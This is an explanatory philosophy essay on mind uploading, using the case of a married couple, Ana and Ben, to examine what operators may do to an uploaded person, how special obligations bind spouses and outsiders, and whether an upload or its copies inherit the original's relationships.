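# What relationships with other people require in the treatment of uploaded or simulated persons

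## What is an uploaded person, and what could be done to one that affects other people?

Mind uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind from a brain to a computer. Someone would scan the brain in enough detail to record how its cells connect and behave, and a computer would run a model built from the scan. If the model were good enough, it would remember what the person remembered, care about the same things and resume the person's unfinished conversations. Researchers tend to call the technical project "whole brain emulation" and what happens to the person "uploading".

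Much of the philosophy of uploading takes the point of view of the person about to be scanned. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) divides the self-interested question "will I survive?" into whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. But whoever controls the computer could do things to an uploaded person that nobody can do to a body, such as run two copies of her or pause her for a decade. Much of this would also affect her family and friends. How far do those relationships limit what anyone may do to her, and what does she still owe the people in them?

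### Uploads, replicas and operators

Here, an *upload* is a person whose mind runs on a computer after being copied from a brain. A *simulated person* is any conscious person who runs on a computer, including uploads and people made from scratch who never had a body. A *digital replica* is a system that imitates a real person's speech or looks, whether or not it is conscious or is that person. Replicas already exist, but uploads don't. The *operator* is whoever controls how an upload runs, such as an AI, a company, a state or a relative.

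It is easy to blur uploads and replicas, since both might talk just like the person. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, separate them by what produces the talk. They adopt a distinction from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation, in this technical sense, matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the causes inside it. An emulation gets the same outputs by implementing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can pick up the writer's style and opinions, but a diary holds far less information than a brain does, so a question about a childhood memory that never made it onto the page will most likely get a plausible fabrication. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there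 isn't one. (The vocabulary collides here, unfortunately: a "simulated person" in the sense above may well be an emulation in theirs.)

The forum essay *3. Uploading* treats the method as unimportant. It would count even a model fitted to masses of statistical data about one individual as an upload, perhaps with the same architecture as an ordinary language model, if it reproduced the person's behaviour accurately enough. That standard may be adequate for votes and legal rights, the essay's main subjects, but it looks too loose for relationships. A wife who remembers the night of an argument is not interchangeable with a system that guesses what she would say about it, even if her husband can't tell from the conversation which one he is talking to.

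The assumption that uploads are conscious is contested. Biological theorists of consciousness hold that nothing nonbiological can be conscious, while functionalists hold that the right causal organisation is enough. Chalmers leans towards the functionalists. Suppose each neuron in a person's brain is replaced, one at a time, with a device that does exactly the same job, so that the person behaves as before. Either consciousness vanishes all at once when one neuron is replaced, or it fades while the person sincerely insists that nothing is different, or it stays. Chalmers finds the first two very hard to believe. His argument assumes that perfect functional replacements for neurons are possible, and it leaves open whether the conscious being at the end is the same person as at the start. If the biological theorists are right, an upload is an elaborate replica that isn't conscious, and the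 original person's family has been bereaved. From here on, we assume they are wrong.

### Ana and Ben

Ana and Ben have been married for twenty years when Ana becomes an upload. Ben has a temper, and neither has forgotten an old quarrel between them. Each values the other and the marriage for their own sake.

In the simplest version of the case, the scan destroys Ana's brain, a company then runs a single upload of her, and Ben, still living in his body, talks to her through a screen. Other versions change a detail, such as having Ben run the computer himself or become an upload too. The case includes the temper and the quarrel because long marriages contain such things, and because they are what a well-meaning operator would be most tempted to remove.

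What happens to Ana's brain during uploading matters a great deal to her husband, Ben. In destructive uploading, as Chalmers describes one form of it, technicians freeze the brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer model. Ben is left with one candidate for his wife, and he may also have to arrange a funeral. Non-destructive copying would require imaging a living brain in enough detail to capture what its synapses are doing, and Chalmers saw no sign that this would be possible soon. If it were, Ben could take Ana home from the clinic while a second Ana, who remembers their wedding equally well, runs on the company's server. Chalmers says it is natural to give the biological original the friends and possessions, but whether that is right depends partly on theories of personal identity. He also describes a gradual route, in which tiny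 devices learn to do the work of the neurons and replace them one at a time. The brain is gone by the end, but Ben never has two candidates for his wife at once, and there is no obvious day on which he loses her.

No one has uploaded a human being, and no one is close. Mapping a brain's wiring at the level of single synapses is still destructive and done after death. Zanichelli and colleagues put the largest human sample at about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, in which researchers had fully checked 104 of roughly 16,000 cells. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems claimed to have connected an emulation of a whole fruit fly brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* traces the startup's brain model to a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*,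 points out that the Shiu model gives every neuron the same settings, and that a wiring map leaves out the exact strength and delay of each synapse. He concludes of the year's many virtual flies that "we have not uploaded flies". Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* expects the first human brain to run on a computer within the next few decades, whereas *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, concludes that whole brain emulations will not arrive soon and may never do so.

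### What an operator could do

Suppose that the technology does arrive. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that someone could imprison, copy, manipulate or murder a digital mind entirely inside one computer, where nobody else would see it, and they suggest that society may need something like child protection services for such minds. Their worry is for the mind in the machine. The same operations look like this from Ben's side:

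- Copying: a second Ana has the same memories of Ben and the same reasons to call him, and he never agreed to have two wives.
- Pausing: Ana notices nothing, while Ben waits and gets older, and may die before anyone starts her again.
- Deleting: Ben loses her, for good if there is no backup.
- Running her faster or slower than other people: she and Ben no longer live through the same amount of time, and past a certain point they can't hold a conversation.
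- Editing her memory or character: Ben finds himself married to someone who no longer remembers the quarrel, or who remembers it and has stopped minding. (A poor scan could do this by accident.)
- Moving her to another world: she may have good company there and no line to Ben.
- Replacing her companions: the operator gives her a gentler Ben, and the original loses his place in her life, perhaps without either of them finding out.

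Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of the computation, so the time Ana lives through equals clock time multiplied by her speed relative to a human's. At a thousand times human speed, she lives through eleven months while Ben sleeps for eight hours, and she waits well over an hour if he takes five seconds to think of a reply. At a thousandth of human speed, one of her days takes nearly three years of his. An operator could change her speed without malice, for financial reasons unrelated to her marriage. In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson's book about a society of emulated people, the cost of running someone is roughly proportional to speed, probably across a range from a million times faster than a human to a million times slower. An operator short of money would therefore have an ongoing reason to slow Ana down, and one who sells her labour might prefer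 to speed her up.

Backups are almost pure insurance for Ana, but restoring one can erase her memory of something that matters to Ben. Hanson estimates that emulated people could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of subjective time. Suppose the company saves only one a day. On Sunday evening Ana and Ben finally settle their quarrel. That night the machine fails, and the company restores Saturday's copy. For Ana, the damage is a day of amnesia. But Ben made peace with someone who now has no idea that it happened, and he has to decide whether to tell her or have the argument again. Merging copies could produce odder results. *3. Uploading* predicts that copies could effectively merge after living apart for hours, days or even months. If one Ana forgave Ben during those months and another grew tired of him, it is hard to guess what the merged Ana would feel, and Ben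 would have had no say in it.

"Moving" an uploaded person can mean transferring her to another computer or changing her surroundings. Bostrom and Shulman think that a transfer from one computer to another can satisfy a person's interest in survival and, if consensual, need not be objectionable. Such a transfer may not affect Ben, because Ana can run in a different building and still pick up the same phone. A change of surroundings does affect him if it cuts their connection, and the operator could make that change without moving Ana to new hardware.

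When a companion is replaced, much depends on what the replacement is. If the gentler Ben is a replica, Ana is devoted to something that may have no feelings about her. If he is a simulated person, made from scratch or from an edited copy of her husband, then he is someone new, who may love Ana and would have a complaint of his own if the operator later put the original back.

Discussions of what uploads need protection from tend to leave out these other people. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* lists seven rights for conscious emulations, including rights against unwanted shutdown, experiments and changes to their source code, and all seven concern what happens to the emulation itself. The exception in the article comes from Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford, who asked in a 2013 talk whether a human emulation has a right to run in real time so that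 it can deal properly with people outside the computer. Such a right would protect Ana's access to others, but it would still be her right. Nobody in the article asks whether Ben has any claim to her running at a speed that lets him talk to her.

### Who owes what to whom

Suppose the company slows Ana to a tenth of normal speed to save money. What she used to tell Ben in ten minutes now takes an hour and forty minutes of his evening. Something seems to have gone wrong between the company, Ana and Ben, and it helps to consider each of them separately.

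Ana may owe it to Ben and the others in her life to spend some of her savings on faster hardware, or at least to keep up the Sunday call. She may also have made promises before the scan that nobody thought to cancel. Ben and the others may owe Ana patience, and possibly more. She may not notice from the inside that anything has changed, so Ben may be the only person in a position to complain on her behalf. The company may owe something to both of them. It is not a party to their marriage, but it controls whether they can speak to each other, which gives it a hold over Ben as well as Ana. Bostrom and Shulman note that with digital minds, software piracy can be tantamount to kidnapping. Kidnappers generally want something from the victim's family, so someone who pirated Ana might be targeting Ben too.

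People easily infer an answer to one of these questions from an answer to another, and most of these inferences are invalid. Ana may be free to leave Ben, as any wife is, but it doesn't follow that the company may take her away from him. Ben may owe Ana a better temper, and Ana may owe Ben a visit, but the company may still have no right to change his temper or make her go. One person can also have both roles. If Ben is the operator, he has a husband's duties and an operator's powers, and his temper becomes a much more serious matter, because when angry he could switch Ana off for a week rather than just refuse to speak to her.

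Bostrom and Shulman write that a parent has at least two reasons not to harm their own child. The first is the child's moral status, which gives everyone a reason. The second is a special obligation, meaning a duty someone has to particular people because of a relationship with them. Ben likewise has both kinds of reason to treat Ana well. The company clearly has the first, along with any duties in its contract. It is much less clear whether Ana and Ben's marriage gives the company any further reason not to interfere with it.

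## Why do relationships create obligations, and do they bind outsiders?

Knowing why Ana and Ben's marriage binds the two of them helps in judging whether it also binds the company that runs her. Most people think Ben owes his wife more than he owes a stranger. *Families, Nations, and Strangers* (Scheffler, 1995) describes three ways in which he owes her more, according to ordinary moral thought. He must give Ana some things that he need not give other people at all, such as his company in the evenings. He must make greater sacrifices to help her than to help a stranger. If he can help only one of them, he may have to choose Ana even when the stranger's need is somewhat more urgent.

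Consequentialists, who hold that the right act is the one with the best overall results, can explain part of this. Ben knows what Ana likes, and neglect from a husband hurts more than neglect from a stranger. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* points out, his duty to her then depends on whether helping her does the most good. If Ben could do one unit more good for a stranger than for Ana, with no bad side effects, he ought to help the stranger. He ought even to neglect his own marriage if he could do more good by helping to save someone else's. Philosophers who can't accept that have looked for the source of the obligation in something between Ben and Ana.

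### Promises, dependence and shared history

Voluntarists think special obligations come from undertakings, so Ben owes Ana something special because he took it on. Marriage suits their view because it comes with vows, but Ana and Ben's vows will not have covered details such as processor speed. If they promised to stay together until death, they could disagree about whether a destructive scan counts as death. A voluntarist can reply that people also make commitments without putting them into words, through a long series of acts, none of which matters much alone. Twenty years of dinners and hospital visits look like such a series. Ana's obligations to her mother are harder to explain this way. Jeske, in *Families, Friends, and Special Obligations* (1998), observes that she did not choose to be her mother's daughter or her brother's sister, and asks why such facts should matter morally. A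 strict voluntarist has to say that they don't, and that Ana owes her mother only what she owes anybody, unless she has agreed to more.

Voluntarism applies only to special obligations, so the company still may not torture Ana. But anything special it owes her has to come from an undertaking, such as its contract with her. If she signed terms that let the company slow her down, she has no special complaint when it does. Ben has none either, because he signed nothing.

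Robert Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) bases these obligations on vulnerability instead. It argues that everyone has a general duty to protect people who are vulnerable to their actions, and that special obligations are applications of this duty. Ben can hurt Ana more than most people can, so he has to take more care. This explains duties to infants and frail parents without assuming a promise. The duty also applies to the company without further argument, because the company has more power over Ana than any husband has over his wife, and it has power over Ben too.

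Abizadeh and Gilabert (2006), in *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?*, describe Goodin's model of "assigned responsibility", on which special duties are a way of dividing the moral community's general duties efficiently. If this model is right, and a simulated companion could comfort Ana more reliably than her husband Ben does, the job should go to the companion. The trouble is that the model gives their marriage no weight of its own.

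In "Relationships and Responsibilities" (1997), Samuel Scheffler argues that we have good reason to value some of our relationships for their own sake, and that valuing a relationship in this way partly consists in seeing it as a source of reasons to act on the other person's behalf. So we have good reason to see ourselves as having special obligations. The argument rests mainly on the claim about valuing. Suppose Ben says that he values his marriage to Ana for its own sake, but that her being his wife has never given him a reason to do anything for her that he wouldn't do for a neighbour. It would be natural to doubt that he valued it. Scheffler concludes that a sceptic about special obligations has to deny that we have good reason to value our relationships, which few people want to do. His argument shows that Ben has reason to *see himself* as obligated, which is not quite the same as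 his being obligated. But if Ben's reasons are good ones, it isn't clear what more a sceptic could ask for.

Niko Kolodny applies a similar idea to love. His thesis, as quoted in the blog post *On "Love as Valuing a Relationship"* (2007), is that "one's reason for loving a person is one's relationship to her". On this view, Ben's basic reason for loving Ana is their marriage rather than her wit, which is also why a wittier woman would be no substitute. The blogger thinks the thesis has "bootstrapping" problems as an account of what love *is* (roughly, a love that consists in valuing a relationship seems to need the relationship to exist first), but not as an account of what gives people reasons for love. Ben needs only a reason to love Ana, and their twenty-year relationship gives him one.

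Emergencies are awkward for these views. Suppose that Ana, before the scan, is drowning next to a stranger, and Ben dives in for Ana. If the relationship grounds his obligation, his reason seems to be that her death would end the marriage, which is a strange reason to rescue someone. Some philosophers whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys therefore treat relationships as *intensifiers*. Ana's danger gives anyone a reason to save her, and her being Ben's wife makes that reason much stronger for him. These philosophers have more trouble explaining loyalty, because there is no general reason to be loyal to everybody that a marriage could strengthen. If they are right, the company already has the same basic reasons as Ben, at ordinary strength, to consider Ana's interests, including her interest in her marriage.

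Scheffler notes that the relationships people cite as sources of duties, from siblings to teammates to compatriots, have no obvious feature in common, and that almost any tie that matters to people may seem to them to create duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests his view with an imaginary West Side Reading Group, whose organisers declare everyone in the neighbourhood a member. The group is worthwhile, and a well-read resident may have good reason to value belonging to it, but she does nothing wrong by never attending. An operator could do the same to Ana on a larger scale by moving her to a simulated village and telling her that the villagers are her friends. A defender of Scheffler can reply that being listed as a member is not yet a relationship, and that what people have reason to value is usually a history of dealing with each other. Marriages, friendships and most families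 meet that standard, but friendships that exist only in the operator's records do not.

### Who could complain about such obligations?

The people in a relationship could object to the obligations it is said to create. Ana never agreed to be anybody's sister, so why should having a brother mean she owes him anything? This is the voluntarist objection, and it appeals to freedom. In the lecture, Scheffler replies partly by describing ordinary moral opinion, which holds that we are born to parents and in places we didn't choose, and that our later choices never entirely remove the responsibilities that result. "Relationships and Responsibilities" also argues that if Ana has good reason to value her relationship with her brother, she has reason to see herself as having responsibilities to him, whether or not she chose him. Voluntarists also accept many unchosen duties to strangers, so the lack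 of choice can't be their only concern. Still, a reason to value something is weaker than a requirement to go on serving it. If Ana finds her brother unbearable, Scheffler's argument leaves open how much she still owes him.

Scheffler uses three people to explain the distributive objection, which is a complaint on behalf of outsiders. A, B and C start with equal duties to one another. Then A and B join a group, and each must now put the other ahead of C. Besides the rewards of belonging, A and B now have stronger claims on each other's help. C has neither benefit, and he is now a lower priority for A and B even though he owes them as much as before.

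The distributive objection is stronger if an upload's relationships bind its operator as well as its spouse. Suppose C is Carla, another upload on the company's server, who has outlived everyone who knew her. If Ana is entitled to run at Ben's speed because she has a husband to talk to, and computing power is scarce, then Carla runs slower. Carla never had a claim on Ben's evenings, but Ana's entitlement leaves her with less time of her own.

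Scheffler considers the reply that close relationships could not exist unless people committed themselves to putting each other first, and that morality must leave room for such great goods. He thinks this is unlikely to satisfy the objectors. It shows at most that Ana and Ben *may* make such a commitment, while the objectors asked why they *must* then honour it at Carla's expense. His later position, as Abizadeh and Gilabert report it, is that special responsibilities are "presumptively decisive reasons". They settle what to do unless something else is weightier, as the needs of people like Carla sometimes are. He thinks that loyalty and equality really do conflict, and that we should look for a reasonable accommodation instead of giving up either.

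Abizadeh and Gilabert think he has misidentified the conflict. Relationships are among the basic goods of a human life, so anyone who cares about people equally has to care about their relationships, which creates both general and special duties. Particular duties can still clash, but caring about people equally does not in itself conflict with loving particular people. The company may therefore owe Carla a chance to have relationships, and slowing Ana down until she loses hers is a poor way to provide it.

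### Does the valuing have to be mutual?

So far Ana and Ben have each cared about the other. In *mutual valuation*, each party values both the other and their relationship for their own sake. Brogaard (2023) requires something similar between adults. In *Moral Partiality and Duties of Love*, she argues that only loving relationships ground special duties, and that two capable adults have a loving relationship only if each has certain desires toward the other, including a desire for the other's good.

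Unrequited love gives some support to her view. Suppose that Dan, a former colleague, has been in love with Ana for ten years, based on some meetings and a Christmas card. Ana owes him honesty and a little tact, but she doesn't owe him a weekly call, however much it would mean to him. If devotion alone created such obligations, anyone could put Ana under one by falling in love with her, and an operator could obligate her to a thousand simulated people by creating them to adore her.

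But a newborn doesn't value its relationship with its father for its own sake, and he owes it more than he owes his friends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses David Archard's explanation that people who cause a child to exist thereby incur an obligation to see that someone cares for it adequately, though they need not do so themselves. If Archard is right, some operators have special obligations too. A company that makes a gentler husband for Ana from scratch has an obligation to the husband before he values anyone. Archard does have to explain how much of a causal contribution is enough, because a landlord who rents a flat to a couple also contributes to the existence of their child. A firm that only rents out servers could argue that its role is like the landlord's.

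Estranged parents are a harder case. Suppose Ana and her father stopped speaking fifteen years ago, and neither values what is left of the relationship. Voluntarists will ask what obligations she ever agreed to take on. On the vulnerability account, it matters whether he needs her and whether he has anyone else. On Scheffler's account, it matters whether she has good reason to value the relationship, which she can have even if she doesn't value it. She probably has such a reason if he raised her well and they fell out over money, but probably not if he beat her. If she has one, she should answer when he writes from the hospital.

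Special obligations therefore don't require both people to value the relationship. Nor is it enough that both do, since two members of a violent gang can be devoted to each other and to their partnership. Whether both people value the relationship matters more for what outsiders may do. An outsider who breaks up a relationship that only one person values may be doing the other a favour. He doesn't have that excuse if both value it, and he is acting against two people, unless something is wrong with the relationship or with how they came to value it.

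### Abuse, servility and manufactured devotion

Scheffler gives the example of a wife who thinks she must honour her relationship with an abusive husband. She values the relationship but has no good reason to. Abizadeh and Gilabert explain this by separating what is valuable for its own sake from what is valuable unconditionally. A marriage can be valuable for its own sake because it is part of a good life, and not just a means to one. But it can't be part of a good life if it systematically undermines the wellbeing of the people in it. They also think that a relationship creates special responsibilities only if it doesn't violate certain moral constraints, so membership of the gang would create none. Slavery fails both tests, so even a slave who is devoted to his master has no special responsibilities to him.

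Voluntarists can discount promises made under threat, but people also make servile promises freely. To exclude those, a voluntarist needs a further principle, such as Alistair Macleod's view that an act creates moral duties only if the act was itself permissible. But a timid woman who promises to obey her husband isn't obviously doing anything impermissible, even if he shouldn't accept the promise. The vulnerability account correctly implies that a master owes his slave protection, but abusers can be vulnerable too. A violent husband who couldn't cope if his wife left is very vulnerable to her choices, and it would be grotesque if that were a reason for her to stay. Goodin's defenders can say that someone else should look after him, but then vulnerability alone doesn't determine who owes what.

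An operator could also manufacture the devotion. If the company edited Ana to adore someone and she then made him a promise, the promise would bind her no more than one she made under drugs. Suppose instead that the company creates two people overnight, with memories of a twenty-year marriage. On the relationship account, they have been together for one night and falsely believe it has been twenty years. If nobody tells them and they live together for the next ten years, those ten years are real, and an outsider who then separates them takes something from them. The company still can't cite the devotion it installed as a reason why either of them must stay.

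As described, Ben's temper is not in this class. A temper and an old quarrel can make some evenings miserable without systematically undermining Ana's wellbeing. But if she is frightened of him, or has arranged her life around not provoking him, the marriage gives the company no reason to keep them in touch. The company would still have to respect her ordinary rights, which never depended on her marriage. It is also a bad judge of whether Ben is abusive, because an operator that wants to move Ana will find it convenient to say he is.

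### Why should the company care?

Even if the marriage is in good order and gives Ben strong reasons to look after Ana, those reasons are only his. Pettit and Goodin, in *The Possibility of Special Duties* (1986), write that a special duty engages only the agent who has it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter has a reason to buy Mary dinner that Paul lacks, because only Peter is her friend. The company is in Paul's position, so the marriage doesn't require it to call Ana on Sundays.

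But even if Paul has no duty to buy Mary dinner, he must not lock Peter in a cellar when Peter is on his way to the restaurant. The company could likewise have a duty, shared by everyone, concerning other people's relationships. *Duties of special relationship* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011) contrasts special duties with constraints that protect everyone, such as the one against torture. If the company must leave Ana and Ben's marriage alone, it is because of such a constraint, which needs a justification.

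The obvious justification is that interfering hurts people. If the company cuts the line, Ben loses the person he has built his life around, and everyone has a duty not to harm others without good reason. This justification doesn't depend on a theory of special obligations, and it means the company has a duty to Ben himself. It also fits some philosophers' views on prison. William Bülow, for instance, argues that society has special obligations to prisoners' families.

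The appeal to harm gives odd results, though. If Ana falls in love with another upload and leaves, Ben may suffer just as much, but it doesn't follow that anyone has wronged him. If the company secretly replaces Ana with a perfect replica on their calls, he may not suffer at all. We could say the replica harms him without his noticing, but then the harm lies in losing the relationship, and we still have to explain why the company should care about that. And if the company only had to relieve Ben's distress, offering him a sedative would be enough.

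Perhaps the company should instead respect what people value, whether or not it values the same things. An atheist, for example, can see why he shouldn't bulldoze a shrine. Hurka, in *Value and Friendship* (2006), describes how T. M. Scanlon uses friendship to argue against the "teleological" view that the only response value demands is to promote it, by bringing it into existence and keeping it there. On that view of marriage, the company would have a reason to break up Ana and Ben if doing so freed enough computing power to save two other couples. Scanlon's alternative, that value can demand other responses, is more plausible for spouses, and something similar seems right for outsiders. The company can respect the marriage by leaving it to Ana and Ben, even though it doesn't have to be loyal to Ben.

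People also value their hobbies for their own sake, but slowing down Ana's drumming seems less serious than cutting her off from her husband. The difference is that a marriage involves another person. Lange, in *The Ethics of Partiality*, notes that someone who gives up playing the drums doesn't seem to do anything wrong, which is a problem for the view that special obligations come from personal projects. Scheffler (2004), in *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons*, also finds an asymmetry between the reasons that come from projects and those that come from relationships. An operator who stops Ana from drumming frustrates only her, while one who cuts her off from her husband frustrates them both and prevents each from doing what they owe the other.

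The problem is harder if the company can edit what Ana values. If it first made her indifferent to Ben, separating them would no longer go against anything she cared about. The reply has to be that respect for Ana already rules out the edit, because she still values the marriage when the company makes the change. Ben also values the marriage afterwards, and the company can hardly excuse the separation by saying that Ana no longer loves him, since it caused that itself.

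Both the appeal to harm and the appeal to respect work better as parts of a case for a right against interference. On one version of the relationship account, special obligations rest on people's weighty interest in goods they can get only within a particular relationship. Ana can talk with many people, but only Ben can look back with her on their quarrel. That interest is supposed to explain what Ben owes Ana, but it can also explain why third parties shouldn't interfere. Abizadeh and Gilabert defend the general claim that the value of relationships creates duties for everyone. European human rights law already has a roughly similar rule. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone a right to respect for their family life, and public authorities may interfere only if the law allows it and it is necessary for a purpose such as public safety or protecting the rights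 of others. A judge who sends a father to prison therefore needs a good enough reason to separate him from his children, even if she has no relationship with them herself.

This is a right against outsiders ending or reshaping the relationship by bypassing the judgement of the people in it. It can't be a right that the relationship continue, because then Ana would not be free to leave. Ana's sister may tell her that Ben isn't good enough for her, and a rival may ask her out, because both leave the decision to Ana. An operator who blocks Ben's calls or edits her affections bypasses her judgement. The right also covers the case of the secret replica, because the company has cut Ben off from his wife even if he doesn't notice. It doesn't protect abusive marriages in the same way, because it is based on people's interest in relationships that are worth having.

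Outsiders can respect such a right for an ordinary couple by leaving them alone. But Ana exists only while the company pays to run her, and every call to Ben passes through its machines, so it is hard to distinguish interfering with the marriage from declining to support it. Blocking Ben's calls is clearly interference, but slowing every upload to a tenth of normal speed because the price of electricity has doubled probably isn't. The company should still warn Ben, and it should speed Ana up on Sundays if it can do so without taking the time from Carla.

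## Does the upload take over the original's relationships, and what if both exist?

A right against interference protects Ana's marriage only for the people in it, so it matters whether the upload is one of them. Suppose the scan destroys Ana's brain, the company starts the upload the next morning, and the upload asks to call Ana's husband, Ben. If the upload is Ana, blocking the call keeps her from her husband. Otherwise, Ana died the day before, Ben is a widower, and the upload is a new person who has Ana's memories but was never married to him.

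### Who wakes up after the scan?

On biological accounts of personal identity, the upload is a new individual, not Ana. Animalists such as Eric Olson hold that each of us is a human organism and lasts only as long as its life processes do. Ana's life processes stopped in the clinic, and the upload has no metabolism to continue them. On this view, the upload's sincere belief that she married Ben twenty years ago is false.

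Psychological accounts, which go back to John Locke, usually imply that the upload is Ana. On these accounts, a person persists through *psychological continuity*, an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character over time. Bostrom and Shulman take roughly this view of uploads, and compare an emulated person's survival to waking from a coma. But defenders of psychological accounts disagree about what has to cause the continuity. Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped the modern debate, distinguished a narrow version, which requires the normal cause (a brain that goes on existing), from wider versions that accept any reliable cause, or any cause at all. On the narrow version, Ana is dead, as animalists also think.

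Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, gives an argument on each side of whether an upload is the original person. The pessimistic one begins with non-destructive uploading. If Ana gets up from the scanner and goes home, it is natural to say that she is Ana and the upload is somebody else. A destructive scan produces the upload in the same way, and it is hard to see how destroying Ana's brain could turn somebody else into Ana. The optimistic argument begins with gradual uploading. If a clinic replaces one per cent of Ana's brain each month, no single month looks like the one in which she dies, and after a hundred months she is an upload. Chalmers writes that he would be happy to upload gradually himself. Perhaps both arguments are right and people survive slow replacement but not fast replacement, but anyone who holds this view has to say how slow the replacement must be.

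Robert Nozick's *closest continuer* theory blocks the pessimistic argument. *Putting your money where your self is* (Woike, Collard and Hood, 2020) breaks the theory into three questions, which are whether anyone later continues Ana, whether any continuer is close enough to her, and whether one is clearly closer than the rest. If two continuers tie, neither is Ana. After a destructive scan, the upload is the only candidate, so she can be Ana. After a non-destructive scan, the woman who goes home has Ana's body as well as her mind, so she is Ana and the upload is not.

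A drawback of Nozick's view is that whether the upload is Ana can depend on what happens to someone else. Suppose the scan leaves Ana in a coma while the upload is already talking to Ben. The upload is his wife if Ana dies overnight but not if Ana wakes up, even though the upload and her feelings for Ben are the same either way. Nozick accepted this. He also thought that how each person weighs body, memory and other features helps to determine who she is, so Ana's opinion about whether the upload would be her should count for more than the company's.

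### Could Ben's recognition make her Ana?

Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)*, think this debate neglects other people. Ana can ask whether she will still be there after the scan, but everyone else has to decide whether to treat the upload as Ana. To them, Ana's identity is a bundle of roles, rights and duties, such as being Ben's wife, her brother's sister and the owner of a flat. Bamford and Danaher compare such roles to being prime minister. Someone can be prime minister only if people accept the procedure that put them in office, whereas a wristwatch would still be a wristwatch if the society that made it collapsed.

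Bamford and Danaher's main example is the Dalai Lama. When a Dalai Lama dies, searchers look for a child who can recount his life or recognise his belongings. Disciples raise the child in the role, and he comes to see himself as continuing the same line. Even outsiders who don't believe in reincarnation can see that Tibetan recognition gives him a real position and duties. Bamford and Danaher add that some of what makes up a person's identity is stored in other people's memories. Scott Bolzan, who lost his memories to severe amnesia, could resume his old identity with help from people who knew him. Benjaman Kyle, who also had amnesia, had nobody to tell him who he was and had to build a new identity.

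If they are right, whether the upload gets Ana's place depends largely on whether Ben and the others will give it to her. They will find this easier if she looks and sounds like Ana, if she changes slowly rather than overnight, and if she starts running the next morning. After thirty years in storage, she would come back to people who had mourned her and moved on, so a company that stored her for that long could end her marriage without altering any of her memories.

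But recognition can be mistaken. Woike and colleagues describe Arnaud du Tilh, who took the name of an absent soldier, Martin Guerre, and lived with Guerre's wife and children for three years. Several villagers vouched for him. Then Guerre came home, and in 1560 the authorities hanged du Tilh in front of Guerre's house. Du Tilh had held Guerre's place in the village without being Guerre. Bamford and Danaher disagree about how far to take their view. On the stronger version, there is no objective truth about which identity belongs to which human, only beliefs about it. On the weaker version, social conditions matter a great deal but may not be the only thing that matters.

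They also say that they are describing how identity works, not defending it. Their account is therefore a better guide to how Ben's family will treat the upload than to how they should. If the family refuses to speak to her because they dislike machines, she will lose her place among them, but their refusal can't make that loss right.

### Two successors

Fission makes all of this harder. Let the scan destroy Ana's brain, and let the company run two uploads from it, one in Oslo and one in Lima. Both remember the wedding. On a simple psychological account each of them is Ana, which leads to a contradiction:

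1. Oslo Ana is the same person as Ana.
2. Lima Ana is the same person as Ana.
3. If two things are each identical to a third, they are identical to each other.
4. So Oslo Ana is the same person as Lima Ana.

But Oslo Ana isn't Lima Ana. Oslo Ana can be talking to Ben while Lima Ana is asleep, and the company could delete one and leave the other running. The third step follows logically from the first two, so at least one of those must be false. Since neither has a better claim to be Ana than the other, it seems that both steps are false and Ana has survived as neither.

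Parfit accepted this but argued that it matters much less than it seems to. If we grant one of the wider psychological accounts, Ana would have had everything people reasonably want from survival with only the Oslo upload running. Starting a second upload in Lima doesn't weaken the connection between Ana and Oslo Ana. So fission can't be nearly as bad as death, even though nobody who exists afterwards is Ana. Parfit concluded that what matters is *Relation R* rather than identity. Relation R is psychological continuity and connectedness with the right kind of cause, and one person can stand in it to two people at once.

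Someone who believes in a further fact about where Ana's experience goes will reject this. Before the scan, Ana might wonder whether she will wake up in Oslo, in Lima or nowhere. If that question has an answer that the psychological facts don't settle, she could have Relation R to both uploads and still lack what she cares about. Parfit's argument depends on his denial that there is any such further fact.

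Michael Cerullo's "Uploading and Branching Identity" (2015) drops a different assumption. On his theory of *branching identity*, Ana's consciousness continues wherever her psychological structure does, so it continues in both Oslo and Lima. After a non-destructive scan, it would continue in both the original brain and the upload. He can answer the objection that this defies logic by distinguishing "continues as" from the "is identical to" of the third step. A river can continue as two channels that are not the same channel. He differs from Parfit mostly on what Ana should expect. Cerullo holds that she really does go on, twice, while Parfit holds that the question of whether it will be *her* is no longer important.

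David Lewis counted people differently, which let him keep both the logic of identity and the claim that Ana survives. On his view, there were always two people, who shared one body until the scan separated them. Ben would then have unknowingly married two women, and every loan Ana signed would have had two borrowers.

Ben can take much the same practical lesson from Parfit and Cerullo. Oslo Ana continues Ana no less fully because Lima Ana exists, and neither can call the other an impostor. If the cause of psychological continuity matters as little as Parfit thought, this remains true when one of the two successors is the original, still in her old body. Nozick disagrees about that case and would say that only the original is Ana. But he also held that we should care about our less close continuers in proportion to their closeness, so even on his view the upload isn't a stranger.

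### What do ordinary people think?

Philosophers have often assumed that common sense rules out being in two places at once. Weaver and Turri tested this in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, using six online experiments with just over 650 US residents. In the first, 100 people read about Derek, who steps into a "quantum teletransporter" on Earth. Half read that he asked to visit his wife on Venus. The other half read that he asked to visit his mother on Mars as well, and that a man stepped out in each apartment and got a hug. Of this second group, 70% chose "Derek hugged his wife and Derek hugged his mother" as the best description. When asked where Derek was at the end, 56% of them ticked both planets, compared with 2% of those who read the one-planet story.

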